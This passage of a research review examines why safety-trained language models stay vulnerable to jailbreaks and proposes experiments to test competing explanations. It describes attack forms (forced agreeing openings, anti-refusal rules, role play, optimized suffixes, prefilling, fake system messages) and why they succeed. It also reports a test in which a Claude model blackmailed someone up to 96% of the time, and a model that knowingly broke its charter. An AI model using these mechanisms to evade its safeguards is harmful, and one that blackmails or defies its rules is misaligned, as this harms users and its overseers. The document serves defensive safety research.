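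Several stages of training contribute to the weakness. Pretraining gives the model the ability to help with harmful requests and an unreliable tendency to refuse them. Supervised fine-tuning makes refusal reliable for the kinds of request in its safety data but leaves gaps elsewhere. Preference training and reinforcement learning can narrow or widen those gaps, and a stage with no safety examples can weaken refusal even if it never rewards a harmful answer. The choice of algorithm predicts little of this. Developers trying to locate the fault in a particular model would learn more from the harmful requests each stage contained, the forms they took, and the replies that training favoured.

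## Whether better training can remove the weakness

Recovery examples, HARC and safety data in mixed forms have each fixed some failures, but the explanations for the weakness imply different limits on such repairs. If refusal is a shallow habit, broader training should deepen it with little loss of helpfulness. If obedience and safety truly conflict, making models safer should continue to reduce helpfulness, however much data developers add. If models recognise harm but don't act on it, training them to do so should help even without many new examples of harm.

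Some theorists go further and argue that training of the usual kind will always leave some way through.

### Behaviour that keeps some probability

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that if a model retains any chance of behaving badly, some prompt will bring the behaviour out. The proof treats the model's distribution over text as a mixture of an ill-behaved part and a well-behaved part:

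$$P=\alpha P_-+(1-\alpha)P_+$$

The weight α is the ill-behaved part's share of the model before it reads any prompt, and safety training makes α small. Every sentence has a score from −1 (very bad) to 1 (very good). One assumption is that the ill-behaved part's average score is at most some negative number γ, whatever the prompt. Another is that its text is distinctive: each further sentence it writes is more probable under *P*₋ than under *P*₊, and the logarithm of the ratio of these two probabilities averages more than some number *d*.

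After the model reads a prompt *s*, Bayes' rule gives the odds that it is continuing in the ill-behaved way:

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

An attacker who writes in the style of *P*₋ multiplies these odds by roughly exp(*d*) with each sentence, so even a tiny α soon stops mattering. Wolf and colleagues show that a prompt of

$$\frac{1}{d}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha}+\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+\log 4\right)$$

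sentences is enough to bring the model's average score below γ + ε. As an illustration, take α at one in a billion, *d* at 5 and ε at 0.1. The formula gives about five sentences. Making α a thousand times smaller adds fewer than two more.

Under some further assumptions, a safety message at the start of the conversation lengthens the prompt an attacker needs in proportion to the message's length, and the model's well-behaved replies during the conversation have the same effect. Generating *n* replies and keeping the best one adds only (log *n*)/*d* sentences to that prompt.

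Wolf and colleagues tried the method on Llama 2 13B Chat, using text from a copy they had fine-tuned to be disagreeable. They estimated that about three sentences would make the chat model disagreeable, and roughly that many did. They also estimated that *d* was five times larger in the chat model than in the base model, and from this they conjecture that RLHF may make bad behaviour rarer but easier to single out. The fine-tuned copy was only a stand-in for the ill-behaved part, which nobody can extract from a real model. The traits they tested were attitudes such as disagreeableness, not willingness to explain something dangerous.

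The theorem also treats the user's words as evidence about how the assistant will behave. This is reasonable for ordinary text, where a rude page usually stays rude. But a chat model receives formatting tokens that mark who is speaking, and developers can train it to stay polite with a rude user. If both parts of the mixture predict user text in the same way, a user's text barely shifts the odds between them, *d* is close to zero, and the guarantee no longer holds.

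The assumption that harmful replies keep some probability is realistic, at least for small open models. In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) tested four models that refused all 100 harmful requests in a benchmark when always choosing the most likely next token. For each request, they built a tree of the model's most probable continuations, used a classifier to judge whether each branch ended in a harmful reply, and added up the probability of the harmful branches. The total was 0.004 in two Qwen 2.5 models and 0.211 in Mistral 7B.

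With the most effective of 18 jailbreak templates, those figures rose to about 0.91 in both Qwen models and 0.78 in Mistral. The Qwen models had a higher leftover probability than Mistral under attack, even though theirs was some fifty times lower on plain requests. This agrees in one respect with Wolf and colleagues' formula, which depends on α only through its logarithm. A lower chance of a harmful reply to a plain request therefore need not make a model harder to jailbreak.

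### Harmful and safe zones

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *Mission Impossible* by counting possible answers. They split a prompt into a concept, such as cutting down a stop sign, and a query, the wording that asks about it. They assume that the concept alone determines which answers are possible, while the query changes how probable each one is.

If there are *n* possible answers, the model's behaviour on a prompt is a list of *n* probabilities, which is a point in a high-dimensional space. The harmful zone contains every point that gives harmful answers a total probability of at least *p*, and the safe zone contains the rest. The threshold *p* should be small, since an attacker needs only about 1/*p* tries to collect one harmful answer. Rewording the query can move the point by a distance of at most ε. The probability that an attacker succeeds is then at least

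$$1-\gamma_s\Big(1-\Phi\big(a+\varepsilon\sqrt{n-1}\big)\Big),\qquad a\approx\frac{|E_h|-1-(n-1)p}{\sqrt{(n-1)\,p\,(1-p)}}$$

Here |*E*ₕ| is the number of harmful answers and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The factor γₛ measures how tightly training packs models into the part of the safe zone that the attacker cannot reach, by comparing the highest density of models there with the density they would have if spread evenly over the whole space.

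The proof relies on a property of high-dimensional spaces. If someone divides probability among a thousand answers at random, the harmful answers almost always receive a total probability close to their share of the list. Nearly every such division therefore lies in the harmful zone if that share is above *p*, or a short distance from the zone if the share is slightly below *p*.

Suppose there are 1,001 possible answers, 50 of them harmful, and *p* is 0.1. Without rewording, a randomly chosen point is almost certainly safe. If rewording can move it by 0.2, the bound guarantees that the attacker succeeds at least 83% of the time. But this assumes γₛ is 1, meaning training has not concentrated models in any region. If γₛ is 10, the bound is negative and guarantees nothing. Safety training is meant to concentrate models in the safest region, so the theorem does not show that successful attacks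 are unavoidable when training does this well.

Su and colleagues attribute part of the weakness to the RLHF penalty for moving away from the reference model, which keeps every harmful answer that model could give possible. For harmful prompts only, they instead compare the trained model with the reference model's replies to the same prompt with a reminder to follow ethical standards added at the start. A DPO version of this method helped against most attacks, lowering average attack success from 42.0% to 37.0% on HarmBench and from 28.4% to 20.9% on 100 AdvBench prompts. A general helpfulness score fell from 6.8 to 6.6 out of 10.

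### Directions that escape refusal

Chen, Liu and Cao (2026), in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, start from a model that reads the harm correctly. They treat the prompt as a point *X* in the space of token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model, and ask what small movements from that point do. A refusal-escape direction moves the model towards answering but leaves its reading of the harm unchanged. In simplified notation,

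$$R(X)=P_{U(X)^{\perp}}\,\nabla_X\,\phi(X)$$

The signal φ rises as the model becomes more likely to answer, and *U*(*X*) contains the directions that affect the model's estimate of how harmful the request is. The projection removes those directions from the gradient of φ. If nothing remains, a small change to the prompt can weaken refusal only by lowering that estimate.

Several parts of the network contribute to *R*, including the normalization steps and the connections that carry activations past each layer. To bring *R* to zero, the attention and feed-forward layers would have to cancel those contributions on every harmful prompt while still producing good answers to harmless ones. The theorem assumes that all the functions involved are real-analytic (equal to a power series near every point) over one connected region that contains both kinds of prompt. The values of such a function on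 any small patch determine its values across the whole region, so exact cancellation on harmful prompts also determines what the same layers do on harmless ones. If good answers require the layers to do anything different, no setting of the weights can achieve both exact cancellation and good answers.

The theorem rules out only exact cancellation of *R* on harmful prompts. A network could still come very close to cancelling it and answer harmless prompts well, just as a steep S-shaped curve is real-analytic yet can stay extremely close to 0 on one side and to 1 on the other. The theorem also assumes, without proof, that the two requirements differ. And an attacker has to type real words, which may not exist in the direction that the mathematics picks out.

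Chen, Liu and Cao also followed straight lines in embedding space from refused prompts to successful jailbreaks of the same requests, using five open models and five attacks. Many intermediate inputs succeeded within the first 5% of the path, and refusal-escape directions accounted for nearly all of the local movement towards answering. The second result is less striking because the experiment used a single direction, among many thousands, to stand for the model's internal representation of harm. Almost any change to a prompt would therefore count as leaving the harm unchanged.

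Only this last theorem describes a trade-off between safety and usefulness, and only under certain conditions. The other two depend on harmful answers remaining possible, so they would hold whether the cause was a shallow habit or a conflict of objectives. None of the three measures how much time, money or skill an attack requires, so training could make attacks much more demanding without contradicting them.

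### Ranking instructions by source

If jailbreaks work because instructions compete, training can teach the model which instruction should take priority. OpenAI proposed this approach, the instruction hierarchy, in 2024. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent version of the training. Messages from the company that provides the model rank highest, followed by messages from the developer who builds a product on it, messages from the user, and text returned by tools such as a search engine.

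The rule for combining them is precise. Let *C*ᵢ be the set of replies that satisfy the instructions at rank *i*, and *B*ᵢ the set of replies still allowed after considering that rank:

$$B_i=\begin{cases}B_{i-1}\cap C_i & \text{if } B_{i-1}\cap C_i\neq\emptyset\\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The model should follow a lower-priority instruction only if it can do so without violating a higher-priority one. For example, if a developer forbids advice on damaging public property, the model should still answer in French when a user asks it to, but it should ignore a user's demand for a list of tools for cutting down a stop sign.

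Training starts with simple tasks, each with a high-ranking instruction, such as never revealing a certain PIN, a blank space for a lower-ranking message, and a short program that checks whether a reply obeyed the high-ranking instruction. A second model, with its safeguards removed, fills the blank with a message meant to make the model being trained disobey. It tests each attempt on the current version of that model and uses the result to revise the message, up to a fixed number of tries. The model being trained then answers the finished prompt several times, the program scores the answers, and reinforcement learning favours those that obeyed the high-ranking instruction.

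The training set contains no ordinary jailbreaks, because no simple program can judge whether an answer is harmful. It does include harmless requests that the attacking model has rewritten to look forbidden, and refusing those counts as a failure. The table shows how the training changed GPT-5-Mini's results, in percent. The unsafe rate was measured on difficult safety-related conversations, with a written safety policy in the trained model's system prompt.

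| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Obeying the higher-ranked instruction, average of 16 tests | 84.1 | 94.1 |
| Unsafe behaviour | 6.6 | 0.7 |
| Resisting OpenAI's internal prompt injection test | 44 | 100 |
| Correct answers to hard science questions (GPQA) | 83 | 83 |
| Chat replies preferred to those of OpenAI's o1 | 71 | 66 |

Training on tasks about PINs and banned words thus made the model safer on subjects the training had not covered. This fits the view that obedience and safety compete, but when the safety policy is a high-ranking instruction, a model that is better at following instructions properly is also more likely to follow that policy.

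Guo and colleagues also measured the trade-off between robustness and helpfulness. When they left out the tasks that penalize needless refusal, average robustness rose from 94.1% to 95.7%, but helpfulness in the safety-related conversations fell from 77.3% to 61.3%. With those tasks included, most of the robustness gain came with only a small loss in chat quality. The two objectives still conflict, but how much depends heavily on the training data.

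### Text that imitates rules

A user can type a passage that looks like a policy file or a notice from the developer. The passage still has only the user's rank, because users of a chat service cannot normally produce the formatting tokens that mark who is speaking. Such text is a good test of hierarchy training, since a model that ranks messages by their true source will treat it as user text, while one that judges authority by style may obey it.

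Guo and colleagues tested a version of this attack in which a fake system message gives the attacker authority. Their model resisted it much better after training, even though the training didn't include this strategy. They also describe an earlier design that adds a learned signal to every token's embedding to show which party wrote it. Users can't forge that signal through the wording of their messages, but the model still has to learn to act on it.

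There is evidence that models respond to the style of authority. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2026) gave six models from 2024 pairs of contradictory formatting rules. For example, the system prompt might require at least ten sentences and the user's message fewer than five. They combined 100 writing tasks with six kinds of conflict and tried each rule in both positions. Given only one rule, the models obeyed it 75% to 91% of the time. When the rules conflicted, the models followed only the system prompt's rule in an average of 10% (Qwen 7B) to 46% (GPT-4o mini) of replies. The larger GPT-4o did so in 41%.

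Stating that the system prompt's rule must always apply raised the rate at which GPT-4o followed it to 64% on short prompts, which is still far from dependable. Appeals to authority, expertise or majority opinion influenced the models more than whether an instruction came from the system prompt or the user. Geng and colleagues suggest that models learn these social cues in pretraining. If so, a false policy file may succeed because it resembles text that people generally obey.

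This study tested only harmless conflicts about format, and its models are now old. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, 2026) tested 32 model configurations five times each and found that compliance with the hierarchy ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. So only some current systems rank instructions reliably on such tests. Systems that handled conflicts between the system prompt and the user well did not always do well when the conflicting instruction came through a tool.

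Training a model to prioritize instructions by source, like training it to refuse, depends on which cases the training data covers. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) points out that existing training sets lack cases in which two sources give the model competing tasks, and that current models handle such cases poorly. Models may learn to handle particular kinds of conflict more readily than the general principle that some sources outrank others.

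### Reasoning before answering

Another remedy is to train the model to reason about a request before replying. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) applies this to the hierarchy, using reinforcement learning to train models to work out how the system's and user's instructions relate. OpenAI developed deliberative alignment for reasoning models such as o1. This method trains a model to recall a written safety policy and reason about how the policy applies to the request.

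All three explanations predict that training a model to reason before it answers should help. The reasoning comes before any phrase of agreement that the prompt requires, gives the model a chance to resolve conflicts between instructions, and puts whatever the model has recognised about the request into text that the answer can build on. A fall in attack success is therefore weak evidence for any one explanation, and the comparisons with other kinds of training are more useful.

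*Enhancing Model Defense Against Jailbreaks with Proactive Safety Reasoning* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) made such comparisons with two small open models that do not normally reason. For the training data, GPT-4o mini rewrote about 5,000 harmful requests in slang, in dialect, or with role play and persuasive arguments. Each training reply to these requests summarised the user's intent, checked it against eight categories of harm, and then refused. Replies to harmless requests gave the same analysis, followed by a normal answer. The table shows attack success on Mistral 7B, in percent. None of the rewritten training requests used the first four attacks in the table.

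| Attack | Original model | Varied wording, no reasoning | Reasoning, no varied wording | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order to open with a set phrase | 92 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Rules against refusing | 76 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Rules that force a short, plain style | 90 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Order to answer in a data format (JSON) | 95 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Role play | 72 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Optimized suffix (GCG) | 89 | 88 | 50 | 38 |

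The first four rows show the form instructions, whose success Wei and colleagues attributed to competing objectives. Refusal training without reasoning removed most of their effect, even though the training data contained no form instructions. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that more safety data cannot settle the conflict these attacks exploit. Yang and colleagues credit varied wording with much of the protection against these attacks, but in their own results, reasoning alone did at least as well as varied wording alone in every row. The exception to these improvements is the optimized suffixes, which still worked 38% of the time after training with both reasoning and varied wording.

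A simpler comparison in the same study supports the recognition view. Adding safety instructions to the user's message, without any training, cut the success rate of the set opening phrase from 92% to between 0% and 4%, depending on the wording. Mistral could evidently already recognize these requests as harmful, but the form instruction had kept it from refusing them.

The training reduced the Mistral model's scores only slightly, by 2.5 percentage points on school mathematics and 2.7 on a general knowledge test. Those tests do not measure over-refusal, which the training can cause. When Yang and colleagues dropped the harmless examples from the training data, both models scored zero on both tests because they had learned to refuse everything.

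Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025) used far less data in *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*. They fine-tuned models to state the intent of a request before answering it, using 100 disguised harmful requests and several times as many harmless ones. The replies did not label the request as safe or unsafe, so that one wrong label would not cause a needless refusal. In the table, PAIR has another model reword the request, and the adaptive attack searches through up to 200 variations. The figures are attack success rates in percent, and an attack counts as successful only if the judge gave the reply the highest harm score.

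| Model and attack | Original | Extra refusal training | Intent stated first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, PAIR | 88 | 98 | 19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, adaptive | 90 | 92 | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prefilling | 41 | 23 | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, PAIR | 99 | 100 | 22 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, adaptive | 99 | 94 | 49 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, prefilling | 56 | 61 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, PAIR | 98 | 96 | 40 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, adaptive | 63 | 48 | 0 |

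Training on more refusals of plain harmful requests barely helped and sometimes hurt, as we would expect if those refusals only reinforced a habit tied to plain wording. But this extra training contained no disguised requests, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of stating the intent from the benefit of seeing disguises. The prefilling results also depend on a marker that the developer adds after each request to prompt the model to begin its analysis. Someone running the model on their own computer could leave the marker out.

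### Teaching the reasons behind the rules

In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models that mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, and keeps firm rules for a few especially serious matters. Anthropic hopes that a model that has learned the reasons will apply them to requests that no rule or training example covers.

Anthropic has experimented with teaching such material through synthetic documents, including fictional stories, imitations of ordinary pretraining text, and discussions of who Claude is. These can develop an idea at greater length than a chat. Anthropic also trained on conversations in which the user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice in keeping with the constitution. The forum post *teaching claude why* quotes the company's figures for a test in which the model could blackmail someone. Claude Opus 4 did so up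 to 96% of the time, and no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so. The change is large, but these models differ in many other ways, and declining to blackmail is a different skill from recognizing a disguised request.

Li, Wichers and colleagues reported in May 2026 that training a model on documents about its specification, between pretraining and fine-tuning, can shape what the model learns from later examples. They call this Model Spec midtraining. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found the same kind of effect and then tested how easily it breaks.

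The main experiment used an invented world in which the model assigns crews to trading ships. One set of documents described dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, and another described dispatchers who minimise cost. GLM-4.5-Air was trained on 190 million tokens of one set or the other, then fine-tuned on 8,192 assignments that were consistent with both motives. The documents determined which motive the model followed in test cases where the two conflicted: the model trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and the one trained on the cost documents chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

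Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the cheaper crew in violation of the charter. After this change, the charter model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation it could still state the rules, and it expressed a preference for them over profit about as often as before. Researchers find the same gap between knowledge and behaviour in jailbroken models. In a related experiment with reinforcement learning, a model sometimes quoted the charter in its reasoning and chose the cheaper crew anyway.

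The documents also helped only partly with rules that the fine-tuning examples never used. The examples covered five of the charter's seven clauses. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two 53% of the time when trained on documents about the whole charter and 19% of the time otherwise. For Gemma 3 27B, the rates were 37% and 26%. The benefit shrank when the documents described those two clauses without showing anyone follow them. Most conditions had only one training run, and companies may have better methods. But in ordinary post-training, far more than 2% of examples reward doing what the user says, and these could easily override the reasons a model learned earlier.

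Results nearer to commercial training are also mixed. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model similar to o4-mini on stories about AI systems that choose the right action, before using reinforcement learning to improve its abilities. According to Baines and colleagues, the effects tended to disappear during reinforcement learning, and there was no clear improvement in realistic conversations. They also cite a study of constitutional documents that found weaker effects when the model had to resist active pressure, as it must in a jailbreak.

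### What the model resists and what a filter blocks

Companies often surround a model with other safeguards, such as a second model that reads each reply and blocks bad ones. When a commercial service declines a request, or an attack on it succeeds, an outsider usually can't tell which part was responsible. The earlier results for persuasive arguments on Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, for example, show that rewording still matters in recent systems, but not how much of their remaining safety comes from training.

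Guo and colleagues hired 127 people to attack GPT-5-Mini on tasks from their hierarchy training. Attackers could revise their attempts as often as they liked, and those who broke a given combination of system and task would share a bounty, usually $510. Some attacked the original model, some the trained model, and some the trained model with a monitor that checked every reply for violations.

| System | Attempts per task | Tasks broken (%) | Success per attempt (%) |
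|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 33 | 36.2 | 1.5 |
| After hierarchy training | 52 | 11.7 | 0.4 |
| After training, with monitor | 43 | 7.1 | 0.2 |

Training accounted for most of the reduction in successful attacks. Attackers broke about 31 tasks after training alone and 19 with the monitor added, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* ≈ 0.07 by a simple comparison of proportions). They needed roughly 70 attempts per success before training, 250 after it, and 500 with the monitor. The tasks involved goals such as extracting a PIN, so the numbers may differ for requests that a model has separately learned to refuse.

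A longer test with an automated attacker gave a similar result. Guo and colleagues removed the safeguards from a GPT-5 model and used reinforcement learning to train it to attack the improved GPT-5-Mini, whose weights stayed fixed. The attacker's success rate began low and climbed steadily as it learned. The monitor slowed this adaptive attacker considerably, although on a fixed set of attacks the monitor and similar additions had done little for the improved model, and some had made it worse.

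## Experiments that would tell the explanations apart

Attacks succeed less often against models trained to reason before answering, but every explanation predicts that. To separate the explanations, researchers need to change one part of training at a time and test the same harmful content in several forms. They can do this with small open models because they can start from a base model and choose all the post-training data.

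### Training the models

One suitable experiment is to run supervised fine-tuning on several base models, varying both the amount of instruction-following training and the form of the requests in the safety data.

To vary how much practice models get at following instructions, half of them train on general instructions, many about format, paired with replies. The other half train on the same replies with the instructions removed, as An and colleagues did in response tuning. The content and style of the replies are therefore the same for both halves, but they differed between Cao and colleagues' datasets.

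The two halves might differ too little in obedience, since An and colleagues' reply-only model still met most of the requirements in its test instructions. Researchers would have to confirm the difference on IFEval, which tests whether models follow checkable format rules. The three versions of Llama 3.1 8B that Klerings and colleagues trained on different safety data scored between 61.8 and 62.9 on IFEval, so that experiment held obedience almost constant.

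The general instructions should include equal numbers of commands, questions and conditionals. Otherwise, models trained on more of these instructions would also be trained on more answers to harmless commands, which could teach them not to refuse commands in particular.

Each half then splits into groups with different safety data. One group gets 900 extra harmless requests and no safety examples. Three others each get 900 harmful requests paired with refusals. The requests are phrased as questions in one group, as commands in another, and as an equal mixture of questions, commands and conditionals in the third. The harmful content and the refusals are the same across these three groups, so only the form of the request differs.

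The mixed set contains only 300 commands. If harmful commands succeed more often after mixed training, as they did for Klerings and colleagues, either that smaller number or the influence of the general commands could explain it. A fifth group, with 300 harmful commands and 600 harmless requests, would show how much the smaller number matters.

### Testing the same content in different forms

Researchers then test every model on new harmful requests, each written as a question, a command, a conditional and a noun phrase. None of the training data contains requests written as noun phrases, such as "tools for removing a stop sign", so the models' responses to these show whether refusal extends to an unfamiliar form.

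Every version of a request has to ask for the same information. In the stop sign example, each version would ask for a list of tools for cutting the sign down, not whether doing so is acceptable. To check this, raters who don't know the experiment's purpose can describe what a full answer to each version would contain, and researchers can drop any request whose versions get different descriptions.

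Other versions keep the command and add one instruction about the form of the response. The response must open by agreeing to help, close with a line that presents the answer as complete, or open with a neutral greeting. The greeting controls for the extra text, as in Wei and colleagues' ablations. The closing line pushes the model to obey without changing the opening words, on which a shallow refusal depends.

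Each harmful request also has a harmless counterpart with similar wording in the same form, because a model that refused everything would otherwise look perfectly safe.

### What each explanation predicts

The models without safety data are the baseline, and every explanation predicts that they should answer most harmful requests. They may still answer some forms of request more often than others, as Klerings and colleagues found, so researchers should compare how much safety training lowers the rate for each form. The table shows what simple versions of three explanations predict for the models with safety data.

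| Test | Instructions override refusal | Refusal depends on familiar wording | Refusal depends on the opening words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form included in the safety data | Low success, rising with instruction practice | Low success | Low success |
| Form missing from the safety data | Like included forms, but commands succeed more | High success, whatever the practice | Like included forms |
| Command with a neutral greeting | Like the plain command | Slightly higher at most | Like the plain command |
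| Command with an agreeing opening | High success, rising with practice | Like the greeting | High success whenever the model writes the phrase |
| Command with a closing line | Higher than the greeting, rising with practice | Like the greeting | Like the greeting |
| Harmless twins | Few refusals in any form | Most refusals in the form used for safety data | Refusals unrelated to form |
| Result that would refute it | More practice never raises success, even with a closing line | Missing forms succeed no more than included ones | The closing line works as well as the opening |

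The view that models recognise harm but do not act on it does not firmly predict these rates, so only tests of a model's internals can refute it.

Several explanations could be partly right, and varying both kinds of training together would reveal some combinations. Suppose extra practice at following instructions made harmful commands succeed more often in models safety-trained on questions, but not in models safety-trained on commands. Instruction training would then override refusal only for the kinds of requests missing from the safety data, and developers could fix the problem by adding them.

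Klerings and colleagues have already found that training a model to recover from harmful openings in its replies, as Qi and colleagues propose, did not remove its sensitivity to the form of the request. We would expect this if that sensitivity is a separate fault from shallow refusals, which affect only the start of a reply.

### Measuring and changing the internal signals

For each harmful request that a model answers, researchers can compare the harmfulness signal with that of a refused version and a harmless twin. If the signal is as strong as in the refused version, the model recognised the harm. If it is as weak as in the harmless twin, the new wording hid the harm, and the recognition view is wrong about that form.

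The probe has to be accurate enough for this comparison, and the one that Klerings and colleagues trained on commands was not. A better probe would be trained on several forms at once and shown to work on new topics and on a form left out of its training.

Restoring the refusal signal needs a control too, because adding enough of it makes a model refuse even harmless requests, such as questions about yoga. Researchers could increase the signal gradually and record the smallest amount that produces a refusal. If the harmful requests that the model answered need much less than matched harmless ones, the model's recognition of harm still moves it towards refusal, but too weakly to produce one. Researchers could also add only the harmfulness signal. If that restored refusal, the link between the two signals would be working, and the problem would be that the model had registered the harm too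 weakly. Removing the refusal signal from requests the model refuses would show whether it has another way to refuse.

Amplifying the feature that marks text as a command may be the most informative test. In Gemma 2 2B, this made the model refuse harmful requests in every other form. But Gemma's safety data may have consisted mostly of commands, so the model could have learned that harmful requests usually look like commands. Repeating the test on models trained only on harmful questions would distinguish three possibilities, shown here with the effect each predicts on refusals.

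| Explanation | Safety data all commands | Safety data all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training made commands a cue for refusal | More refusals | No change, or fewer refusals |
| Commands strengthen obedience against refusal | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| The link between commands and refusal comes from pretraining | More refusals | More refusals |

The control features should affect the refusal signal as much as the command feature does, unlike the random ones that Klerings and colleagues used.

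### A toy version with exact matching

Rewording a real request usually changes its meaning at least slightly. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by using an artificial language. The paper treats a request as an operator, the task to perform, and an operand, the thing to perform it on. Neither is harmful alone, but the combination can be. For example, it is fine to cut down a dead tree or describe a stop sign, but not to cut down a stop sign.

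In the artificial language, each request applies two operators in turn to an operand, which is a string of 15 to 25 symbols generated by a grammar. Each operator replaces every symbol with another according to a fixed rule. Jain and colleagues first trained models of about three million parameters to produce the resulting string. They then trained the models to output a single "null" symbol, representing a refusal, whenever an operator and an operand formed an unsafe combination.

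They built separate versions of Wei and colleagues' two failure modes. For competing objectives, they combined a safe operator with an unsafe one, or mixed safe and unsafe material in the operand. For mismatched generalization, they used operators missing from the safety data. Each did the same thing as an operator in the safety data, so only the form of the request was new.

The table shows the models' percent accuracy in carrying out the unsafe request after three kinds of safety training at the higher of two learning rates. Unlearning here means training on refusals while also lowering the probability of the unsafe answer.

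| Safety training | Plain unsafe request | Safe and unsafe operators | Safe and unsafe operands | Operator missing from safety data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 51.6 | 88.1 | 100 | 100 |
| DPO | 11.8 | 31.5 | 97.2 | 96.1 |
| Unlearning | 5.0 | 27.1 | 98.3 | 98.5 |

These are not ordinary attack success rates. The supervised model scored 51.6% on plain unsafe requests but also produced the null symbol with 99.8% accuracy, and the two could not add up to more than 100% if they counted the same replies. The last column is still clear evidence that a gap in the safety data is enough to make refusal fail when the content is identical and nothing else in the request competes with safety. The two middle columns are less clear because the safety data contained neither kind of mixture, so those requests were unfamiliar as well as conflicting.

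Successful attacks on a toy model produced activations close to those of safe requests. This result may not count against the recognition view for language models, which read about crime and injury throughout pretraining. The toy model's symbols had no harmful meaning before safety training, so it could recognise only what that training taught it.

The toy study's technique for varying the strength of safety training would be useful in the full design. If *W* is a matrix of the model's weights before safety training and Δ*W* is the change that safety training made, researchers can set the weights to *W* + αΔ*W* and vary α. Setting α to zero removes the safety training, and raising it above one strengthens it. Raising α above one made the supervised toy model more robust to jailbreaks without harming its performance on safe requests. In the full design, if fewer attacks in unfamiliar forms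 succeeded as α rose, that would suggest that safety training had a weak effect on how the model handles those forms. If the success rate stayed the same, safety training probably had no effect on them.

### How many prompts

Suppose the true success rates are 20% for commands and 30% for conditionals. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, researchers need this many prompts in each group:

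$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}=\frac{7.84\times(0.16+0.21)}{0.10^2}\approx 290$$

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and set the false alarm rate and the chance of detection, respectively. With 100 prompts per group, a common size in jailbreak studies, a test would have only about a 38% chance of detecting the difference.

Testing the same request in both forms is more efficient. If 15% of requests succeed only as conditionals and 5% succeed only as commands, about 155 pairs are enough to detect the difference. The experiment also tests whether one effect depends on another, which takes more data. Suppose a closing line raises success from 20% to 30% in models with more instruction practice and leaves it at 20% in the others. Detecting that difference in the line's effect takes about 540 prompts in each of the four groups, if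 the groups use separate prompts.

### How many models

Testing a single trained network on more prompts cannot correct for that network's quirks. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, released in October 2026, measures the size of these quirks in 150 models with the same safety training. Each model gave 20 replies to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, and a classifier recorded how often the model did not refuse.

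The researchers then correlated these rates between pairs of models, prompt by prompt. With only 20 replies per prompt, random variation would keep even two identical models from correlating perfectly, so they corrected for it:

$$r_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{r_{ab}}{\sqrt{\rho_a\,\rho_b}}$$

Here *r*ₐᵦ is the observed correlation between models *a* and *b*. Each ρ measures how well the rates from half of a model's replies agree with the rates from the other half, adjusted to the full 20 replies. The table gives the average corrected correlations.

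| What the two models share | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same base model | 0.984 |
| The same pretraining data, but separate runs | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Repeating the safety training hardly changed which prompts worked. Repeating the pretraining changed this considerably, and changing the data as well made little further difference. Repeating a pretraining run with its original random seed, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the data, still produced a different model because of tiny numerical differences in the hardware's calculations. Models from runs that shared a seed correlated at 0.844, not much higher than models from runs with different seeds.

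The same attack template worked best on both models in only 27% of pairs from separate runs. When one template beat another by 10 to 20 percentage points on one model, the order reversed 25.3% of the time on a model from a separate run, but only 2.2% of the time on a model with the same base. Random variation in the replies therefore cannot explain most of the reversals between separate runs.

An experiment on one released model, such as Chua and colleagues' comparison of three attacks on Llama 3.1 8B, is therefore weak evidence about the model's training method. Large effects that appear in many models are more reliable evidence. Conditionals beat commands in all 16 models that Klerings and colleagues tested. Leads of more than 20 points reversed between separate runs only 8.9% of the time, and a correlation of 0.811 means that models from separate runs share most of their weak points. Larger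 models may be more consistent than these small ones.

Chance also affects average success rates. Estimating a data mixture's average from one model gave a standard error of 3.44 percentage points. The difference between two such estimates has a standard error of about 4.9 points, so chance would produce a gap of more than 9.5 points, almost the difference between 20% and 30%, about one time in twenty. Using more prompts would not change this. With three base models for each mixture, the standard error of each average falls to 1.99 points and that of the difference to 2.8.

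The proposed design can do better by applying every kind of post-training to the same base models. In the 150-model study, the choice of data mixture accounted for 49% of the variation in average success, the pretraining run for 32%, and the round of safety training for 19%. If a base model raises or lowers success by the same amount under every kind of post-training, that effect cancels when researchers compare two kinds on that model. This would remove the variation due to the pretraining run, which is about three-fifths of the variation due to chance.

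The computing time is manageable for small models. Two amounts of instruction practice, five sets of safety data, three base models and two rounds of training make 60 models. The 150-model study used about 30 hours on an H200, a powerful AI chip, to post-train each billion-parameter model, so 60 models of that size would take about 1,800 hours.

### What counts as harmful help

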